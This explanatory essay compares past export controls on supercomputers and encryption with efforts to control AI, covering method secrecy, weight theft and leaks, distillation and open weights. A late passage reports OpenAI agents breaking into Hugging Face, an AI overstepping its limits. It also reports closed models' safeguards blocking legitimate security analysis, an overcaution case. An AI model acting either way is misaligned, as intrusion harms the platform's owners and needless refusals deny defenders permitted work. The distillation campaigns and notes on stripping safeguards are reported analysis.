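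The Commerce Department lifted controls on personal computers first. Manufacturers around the world were making millions of them and selling them through a great many dealers, so in January 1985 the department decontrolled early models such as the IBM PC-XT. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, had agreed on controls for those machines. The agreement at first covered a list of about ten models. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

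Ordinary products soon reached the threshold. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The table shows the changes that followed, using figures from Goodman and colleagues and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006).

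| Date of decision | Threshold (Mtops) | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in these countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in these countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in these countries |
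| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in these countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in these countries |

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. Russia, China and India had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones, set at 2,000 Mtops until 2000. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

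### What makes a computer controllable?

Goodman and colleagues argued that the policy depended on three premises: that some important military problems cannot be solved well without fast computers, that some hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and that the computers have features that make control practical. The policy has no purpose without the first two and cannot work without the third.

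They judged whether a machine was controllable from six features:

- **Size.** Small machines are easier to move and don't need special rooms or cooling.
- **Age.** Owners resell old machines, and the manufacturer loses track of them.
- **Scalability.** If customers can add processors themselves, they can buy a small machine legally and turn it into a restricted one.
- **Number in use.** A company can follow a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
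- **Dealers.** A manufacturer that sells through other companies may not know who the final customer is.
- **Entry price.** Below about half a million dollars, many universities and company departments could buy a machine out of their own budgets.

Silicon Graphics sold computers that were hard to control in nearly every respect. In March 1994, one of its models cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer of the cheaper version could switch it off, insert more processor boards and restart it without the company knowing.

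Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model of computer became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, which put the limit of control at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected the limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A threshold below the limit would burden honest sellers without stopping determined buyers, while one much above it would give away military uses that the government could still protect. They found a group of these uses starting at about 7,000 Mtops. In June 1995 at least 250 computer installations worldwide were above the limit, so there was still something to protect.

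The test requires judgement, since people disagree about how much trouble and expense a control is worth. The two-year assumption was also generous, because companies often made 70–90% of a workstation's sales in that time. Still, the method showed why a control on any given use would eventually stop working. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a task needs, while the machines that anyone can buy get faster. Once those machines are fast enough for the task, a hardware control can no longer prevent it. By 1995 they were already fast enough for designing a nuclear weapon that would explode. Controls could remain worthwhile only if new and more demanding military uses kept appearing.

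The 1995 study formed much of the basis for the policy Clinton announced that October. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to find an extremely important use that a hostile country would actually pursue and that still required a computer whose export could be controlled.

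### Clusters

Developing a fast processor cost billions of dollars, and only sales of personal computers and workstations were large enough to cover that. Supercomputer makers therefore started building their machines from the same processors, and anyone else could do the same.

India was early to build a supercomputer from processors sold on the open market. Its weather bureau had installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the conditions and the cost, Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param 8600, which they introduced in 1992. It had 64 main processors, although India had no factories suitable for making them. More than 30 Param systems followed, including some in Canada, Germany and Britain.

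A simpler method is a cluster, a group of ordinary computers networked to work on one problem. Clusters did well on problems that could be divided into independent parts, such as image analysis. They did badly at weather prediction because the parts of the calculation constantly depend on one another's results, which makes the network a bottleneck. Goodman and colleagues therefore did not count clusters when they set the limit of control.

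Five years later, clusters were much harder to leave out. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts, when the licence threshold for Russia and China was 28,000 Mtops. GAO's verdict was a little too sweeping, because a cluster is less useful than a single machine with the same theoretical speed. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. But they added that people in China and India had the expertise to build them, and the export rules could not stop them from doing so.

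By 2000 the government was setting its export thresholds to match the market. In August it expected computers with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 Mtops to be widely available within months, so it chose a limit of 28,000. Congress had required a report on every potential military use of computers up to the new limit. GAO counted 172 known uses, and the president's report mentioned 22 of them.

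Enforcement was weak even for machines above the limit. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. A Chinese military research institute obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor and had to return it. The United States discovered these two cases, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report that officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers in January 2002.

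### Which of these conditions does AI share?

Encryption controls gave way mainly because software is easy to copy, so one person with a copy of PGP could supply the whole world. Published AI weights spread in the same way. Unpublished weights, however, are easier to protect than an encryption method. A good programmer can write a working version of RSA from a description, but someone with a description of an AI model still has to train one, at great expense, or get hold of a copy.

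A control also becomes harder to maintain as the number of suppliers grows. The United States and Japan could agree to control supercomputers in 1984 because hardly anyone else made them. Growth in suppliers is much less of a problem for controls on AI hardware, since few factories make advanced chips. The number of suppliers matters less for AI models, because a single developer that publishes its weights can supply everyone.

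AI has a large civilian market. In the earlier cases, such a market paid for faster processors, put more machines into use than anyone could track, and gave companies a reason to campaign against the rules. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, says that today's critical technologies, including AI, often come from the commercial sector and are harder to regulate when they also have military uses.

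Falling prices weakened the computer thresholds, and the price of any fixed level of AI capability is also falling steadily. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes a similar problem in present export controls, whose fixed technical limits quickly fall behind the industry and need repeated adjustment. A government can raise the limit every year, which may keep the frontier out of a rival's reach for a while, but it permanently gives up control over each earlier level of capability.

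Once an AI model's weights are public, the model resembles encryption software. The hardware for training AI models is closer to the supercomputers of the 1980s, because a few governments can still control the supply.

### How much harm did the loss of control do?

Losing control of encryption turned out to be fairly safe. Criminals and hostile governments gained a way to hide their messages, as officials had warned. But most people use encryption to protect themselves, for instance when they bank online, and one person's strong encryption does not weaken anyone else's. Intelligence agencies also found other ways to read messages, such as covertly influencing encryption standards. If cheap computers and open research had made codes easier to break, the same loss of control would have exposed banks, companies and governments to anyone with a computer.

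Fast computers can do more to help an attacker, but they are of little use alone. A country that designs an advanced fighter on a supercomputer still needs factories that can build it. Simulating nuclear explosions reliably depends on data from real tests, and the few countries that have this data guard it.

AI models can help both defenders and attackers. A model that finds flaws in software helps the owner repair them and an intruder exploit them, so the outcome depends partly on who acts first. Against a biological weapon, having the same model may not help defenders quickly enough, as in Pilz and colleagues' example of the toxin. The mild consequences of giving up control over encryption are no reason to expect a similar outcome for such capabilities.

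## Can AI methods be kept secret?

People could copy an encryption method such as RSA from a description alone. Some AI methods can also be described in a sentence, but others take up terabytes of storage or are very expensive to rebuild, so secrecy protects some much better than others.

### What there is to hide

An architecture is the layout of the mathematical function that makes up a model. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, in 2017. Many later improvements to it can be explained briefly. Kimi K3, for example, is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. A competent engineer who heard this idea in conversation would know what to try.

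The training recipe includes how large each adjustment to the weights should be and what to do when a run becomes unstable. It might fill some documents and a few files of code, so it is easy to take. But the best settings depend on the model's size and the hardware, so a rival who copies the recipe still has to adjust them.

The method for choosing training data can be described briefly, but the resulting dataset is very large. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model, OpenAI collected web pages linked from posts on the forum Reddit that had a score of at least three. Anyone can repeat that from the description. A modern training set runs to trillions of words, and developers also write software to remove duplicates and junk, and pay for material that is not on the open web. To steal the dataset, a thief would have to copy many terabytes without being noticed.

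Reinforcement-learning environments are probably the most expensive item to recreate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. An environment is a task and the software for working on it and scoring it. For example, the task might be to fix a faulty program, with tests that pass only once the fault is gone. Developers need many environments to cover different kinds of work. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Nobody can memorise such a collection, but a thief with the right access could copy the files.

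The easiest secret to pass on is that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their own people to work on it. Similarly, the atomic explosions of 1945 assured Soviet physicists that a bomb could be built.

This knowledge is valuable because testing an idea often costs much more than developing it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips provide. Many small groups can afford that, and Scher knows of no way to detect them all. But many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large models, and a leading laboratory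 has already paid for the large experiments. If one of its researchers tells a friend which of twenty published methods worked in large models, the friend's employer could save much of that cost.

### From open publication to concealment

For most of the 2010s, AI companies published their methods much as universities do. Researchers wanted the credit, and companies wanted the researchers.

OpenAI broke with this habit in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It published a paper on the method but held back the full model, the training data and the training code, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. It published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

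Four years later the company concealed the method too. Its technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, covers test results and safety work at length but omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The report gives competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

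Many other developers have become secretive as well. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on how many of 100 items of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stricter questions and a different set of companies explain some of this, so the drop is not a precise measure of how much more secretive companies became. But six of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, finds that companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release.

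A company that publishes its models' weights may still say little about its methods. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

In 2026 the leading developers publish long documents about what their models can do but very little about how they made them. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers tests of biological and cyber capabilities, automated AI research and the model's safeguards. When the next version came out in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, found no meaningful differences between the training section of its system card and the earlier ones.

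A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires AI developers to disclose a little more. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, they must post summaries of their training datasets, including the sources and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. These summaries will probably help copyright holders more than competitors.

### How long does replication take?

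In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. For months, outsiders had little more than a conference talk and a short summary. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team still came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on the method. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10^25.

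The table adds GPT-2 and two more recent cases. One is AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. The other is the gold-medal score that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Advance | What outsiders had to work from | Who matched or nearly matched it | Interval |
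|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper on the method, without the data or full model | Two Brown University graduates, August 2019 | 6 months |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | Talk and short summary | Academics led by the University of Washington, mid-2021 | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Detailed paper, without the code | Chai Discovery, a start-up, September 2024 | 4 months |
| o1, September 2024 | Announcement and use of a preview version | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
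| Olympiad gold standard, July 2025 | Announcements and the finished proofs | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 months |

Some of these matches are inexact. The academics' system was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. DeepSeek tested its mathematics model on the Olympiad problems after they had become public. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how closely DeepSeek's method resembles theirs.

Hiding the method seems to have made surprisingly little difference to how quickly rivals caught up. Rivals took four months to match both AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind explained in detail, and o1, which OpenAI explained very little and DeepSeek matched. Five cases are far too few to settle this, and the systems differ in size and difficulty. But the cases suggest that much of the delay comes from building and testing, which take months even with a good description of the method.

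The table is also biased towards secrets that failed. People notice when a rival matches a famous result, but a method that has stayed secret won't appear in the table because outsiders don't know it exists. In all five cases, the developers also announced the result themselves, which revealed that it was possible.

### How methods get out

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Tom Brown, the first author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was one of several employees who left to found Anthropic in 2021. California, home to most of the leading American developers, voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take documents or specific secrets but lets them use their general skill. A researcher's sense that a certain approach is a waste of time could count as a secret or as general skill, and it would be very hard to prove where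 it came from.

The field is also small. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. According to Epoch AI, some leave leading companies for smaller ones, such as those who went from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, while others join the leaders from universities and smaller companies. The leaders can pay more, with a junior researcher earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The movement of staff may therefore help the companies with the most secrets at least as much as it hurts them.

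Some companies have gone to court to protect their secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other laboratories' trade secrets.

The best-known criminal case of AI trade-secret theft concerns hardware more than models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. Ding pasted the text into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding did this for about a year from May 2022, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google discovered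 the uploads only in late 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

The verdict may deter others, but it came more than two years after the last upload. The case shows that even a company with excellent security engineers can miss a trusted employee who copies files slowly. But a buyer of such files would still need a factory that could make the chips. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with Klaus Fuchs's drawings.

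Competitors can legally learn a good deal from a public product. When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it also announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and showed that results improved with more of this training and with more thinking time. This gave rivals a direction for their own research. A model's speed is also a clue to its size, and Epoch AI uses it to guess that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer weights than the full versions. Rivals can also gain some of a model's ability through distillation, though this doesn't reveal the method.

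A secret that several companies share lasts only until one of them publishes it. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek explained how to train a reasoning model, after which the other companies had much less to gain from hiding the basic idea. DeepSeek had its own reasons to publish, including prestige and recruitment, and no American company could stop it.

### What secrecy still buys

A secret that lasts only a few months can still be valuable. Epoch AI points out that even a rival who understood a new method on the day of its release would have to start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader made further progress.

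The rival also has to find out which parts of the method matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to run many experiments of their own, whatever they learn from others. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap, particularly as the leading developers copy too.

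This argument is convincing for competition at the frontier. A company with the best model can earn a lot in four months, and by the time others have copied that model, the company may have a better one. Secrecy does much less to keep a fixed capability from spreading, because a latecomer who needs only that capability loses only time.

Developers could guard their methods more closely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates protecting algorithmic secrets as feasible but needing significant effort before it would work in practice. Stricter secrecy would probably also slow the developers' own research, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

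### The request to pause cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic was still openly publishing weaknesses in cryptography that its models had helped to find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another that worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

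*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

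The New York Times revealed on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), the agency also wanted the companies to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

The private discussions stayed secret for months, but a related secret came out through a careless post. Anthropic had shown drafts of other, less alarming cryptography papers to outside experts and the government. thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who claimed to have seen a briefing on the work, posted a hash of one paper's title, a code computed from its text. Nobody can read the original words from a hash, but anyone can check a guess against it. By the next morning someone had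 recovered the title, and Anthropic released the papers that evening.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI announcing that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or even the exact dates of discovery. They announced no pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027.

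The statement cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. A day earlier, Goldwasser had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which accepted that researchers should take care over when and how they disclose dangerous findings, but opposed slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country's borders or a handful of AI laboratories.

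Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But the companies' own account supports the argument, since two of them separately found weaknesses within months. They did not say whether the weaknesses were the same. Academics also independently rediscovered Britain's secret encryption methods in the 1970s.

A pause could still have helped if it gave banks, companies and governments more time to replace vulnerable systems. But they would not hurry until they heard about the danger. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to the newer encryption, and three days later the companies confirmed the reason. Every capable team of mathematicians now knows that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

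## Can a trained model be kept from being copied?

Whatever an AI company spends on chips, data, researchers and failed experiments, the result is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the benefit of all that work. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with GPT-4's weights would also have needed its architecture, which the weights themselves might reveal, and chips to run it. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word on average.)

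The weights of the largest open models take up only one to two terabytes. A copy costs almost nothing to make and works exactly as well as the original. Someone who steals weights leaves the original in place and can hand out any number of copies. Someone who steals ten kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, cannot turn it into twenty. The owner can discover the loss by weighing what remains, and a bomb uses the material up.

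Weights are also hard to get rid of. During training, developers spread many copies of a model across different chips and save intermediate versions. Even an honest company would therefore struggle to prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy, and Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem.

The size of the file helps the defender a little, because a company can watch for very large transfers. Most staff can also do their jobs through software that lets them use the model without copying it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are not held in a single file that a company could guard.

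### Theft and leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then it could not reach everyone who had one. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked too, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

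RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, as cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The companies had shared the weights with people they trusted, and one recipient was enough to cause each leak. Neither seems to have required a break-in.

RAND proposed five security levels to describe how well a company protects its weights. It based them partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Each level matches one tier of the attacker scale that Zhang summarises.

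| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies, which can each run over a hundred a year |
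| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable state agencies |

The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. At SL2, for instance, a company keeps its weights on servers, never on staff computers, and tracks every copy on its network. SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the company gives far fewer people access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and has two independent layers of defence. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

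SL5, the top security level, is much harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a detailed standard for that level, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

The leading laboratories do not publish their ratings on this scale, so outsiders have to estimate them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. The companies' safety policies give some indication of their goals. In May 2025 Anthropic announced tighter protection, close to SL3, which it designed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not a highly sophisticated insider or a state that singled out the company.

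A rival great power could probably steal the weights of a leading model if it made the theft a priority. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. Several national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations they knew of had never become public, so a lack of known thefts would be weak evidence that none had happened.

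### How distillation works

A competitor can gain some of a model's ability without ever touching its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions and tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then trains another model, the student, to produce the same text. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y₁, y₂, … yₙ*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

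*L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

Here *p* is the probability, given the question and the answer so far, that the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote. The total is small when the student would very likely have written the same answer.

A company that owns the teacher can do better, because it can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. Outsiders usually get only the text. They particularly want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because imitating worked solutions is much quicker for the student than finding solutions by trial and error.

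Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. For example, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (an American mathematics contest for school students), MATH (a collection of contest problems) and GPQA Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
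|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student, with 32 billion weights, did well for its size. It needs about a twentieth of the memory of R1, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems, but its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Small models can apparently learn a narrow skill this way much more easily than broad scientific knowledge.

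Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the Qwen models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from could keep all of those abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use.

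Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens of text, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. A competitor could collect 4 billion tokens from a commercial service.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The companies concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

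Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the records. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. If Chinese companies depend on American models, their rapid progress is weaker evidence that the export controls have failed, as Anthropic argues.

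In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, distinguished legitimate distillation from the "large-scale, covert industrial" kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) of distilling American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged Moonshot had used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

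None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese government responded instead. In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said there was no actual evidence, accused the United States of a double standard, and claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models, presumably to suggest that this left little time for copying. This argument is weak if MiniMax really could switch to a new model within a day. In September the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance but did not address the specific allegations.

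### How much did it help?

Even people who doubt the importance of distillation accept that Chinese companies do it. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded with Florian Brand in late July 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert says they extract reasoning from Claude and GPT and train on it. But he thinks this matters less and less because developers have changed how they train models.

A few years ago, a developer could get close to the frontier by training a model on very many good answers. Today those answers mainly prepare a model to learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls that the American start-up Thinking Machines needed roughly 20 to 40 million attempts in its final run. Training on another model's answers can give a developer a head start of perhaps a few months in a particular field, but the developer still has to build difficult tasks and pay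 for the attempts.

The technology writer Ben Thompson argues the opposite, that distillation becomes more valuable as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replies that having a model like Fable grade tens of millions of attempts would be extremely expensive and slow, and might work no better than using the company's own grader.

Anthropic's evidence gives Thompson some support. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, which is the use Thompson has in mind. But the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted could cover only a very small part of a run as large as the one Lambert describes. Rivals may gain more by having a strong model write the tasks, since tens of thousands of good tasks would be enough to be useful. Anthropic says some rivals do this too.

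Lambert also points out that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. A leading public collection of reasoning examples came from an old 32-billion-weight model. Many researchers have tried to improve the collection by using a newer and much better model as the teacher, but the results have been disappointing, and nobody knows why. If copying answers were enough, anyone could now match Kimi K3 by training on its output.

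Lambert is a prominent supporter of open models and opposes restrictions on Chinese ones, so he isn't neutral either. But the American agencies have published little to refute him. Their figures of billions of tokens and millions of requests show that the companies thought distillation was worth a lot of trouble, but not how much it improved their models. By Epoch AI's estimate, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times the number used to distil R1, so the effect could be considerable. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from the latest Claude and once with answers from an older open model. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a test, because they would have to reveal how they got the answers.

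On this evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of work and a lot of compute, but it is not the main reason for their progress. Epoch AI similarly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. Lambert's other explanations for this progress include more chips, some smuggled or rented abroad, and teams that concentrate on a single model.

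### Why companies publish weights

Most people with a copy of a powerful model did not steal or distil anything. They downloaded it because the developer let them.

Moonshot presents the release of Kimi K3 as a service to research and development, but the company also has a commercial plan. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Seven other providers offered the model on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's price. This helps Moonshot because it has too few chips and its own service could not keep up with demand.

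Publishing weights also gets Chinese developers customers who would not send their data to a server in China. Lambert met people in San Francisco who used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 for real work, and Brand's employer runs it on its own system. In Japan, Rakuten built what was then the country's largest model on DeepSeek's V3, which people discovered only by inspecting its configuration files. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* also describes a political motive, since published models can be sent abroad without an export licence and give China influence over the countries that build on them. Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July.

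Alibaba makes much of its money from cloud computing, and Lambert thinks its small Qwen models are valuable mainly because they bring developers to its cloud. Amazon, which has also published weights, has an even larger cloud business and can earn money by renting out computers no matter who made the model running on them. Mistral sells to companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines, so a downloadable model is part of the product it sells them.

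These motives can change quickly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open AI was the way forward. Meta then reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and by April 2026 reports suggested that its next generation would be closed, although the company apparently still planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases that spring, but in July it announced that its next large model would have open weights. The Chinese company Baidu had switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Rising training costs make companies less willing to give their models away, but competition from a successful open model makes it harder for them to charge for a closed one.

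In a public letter in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also argued for release. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, saying that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. A recent incident supported their argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, whose safeguards blocked the work, and had to use open ones. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone who downloads a model can have its safeguards removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not accept the companies' claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

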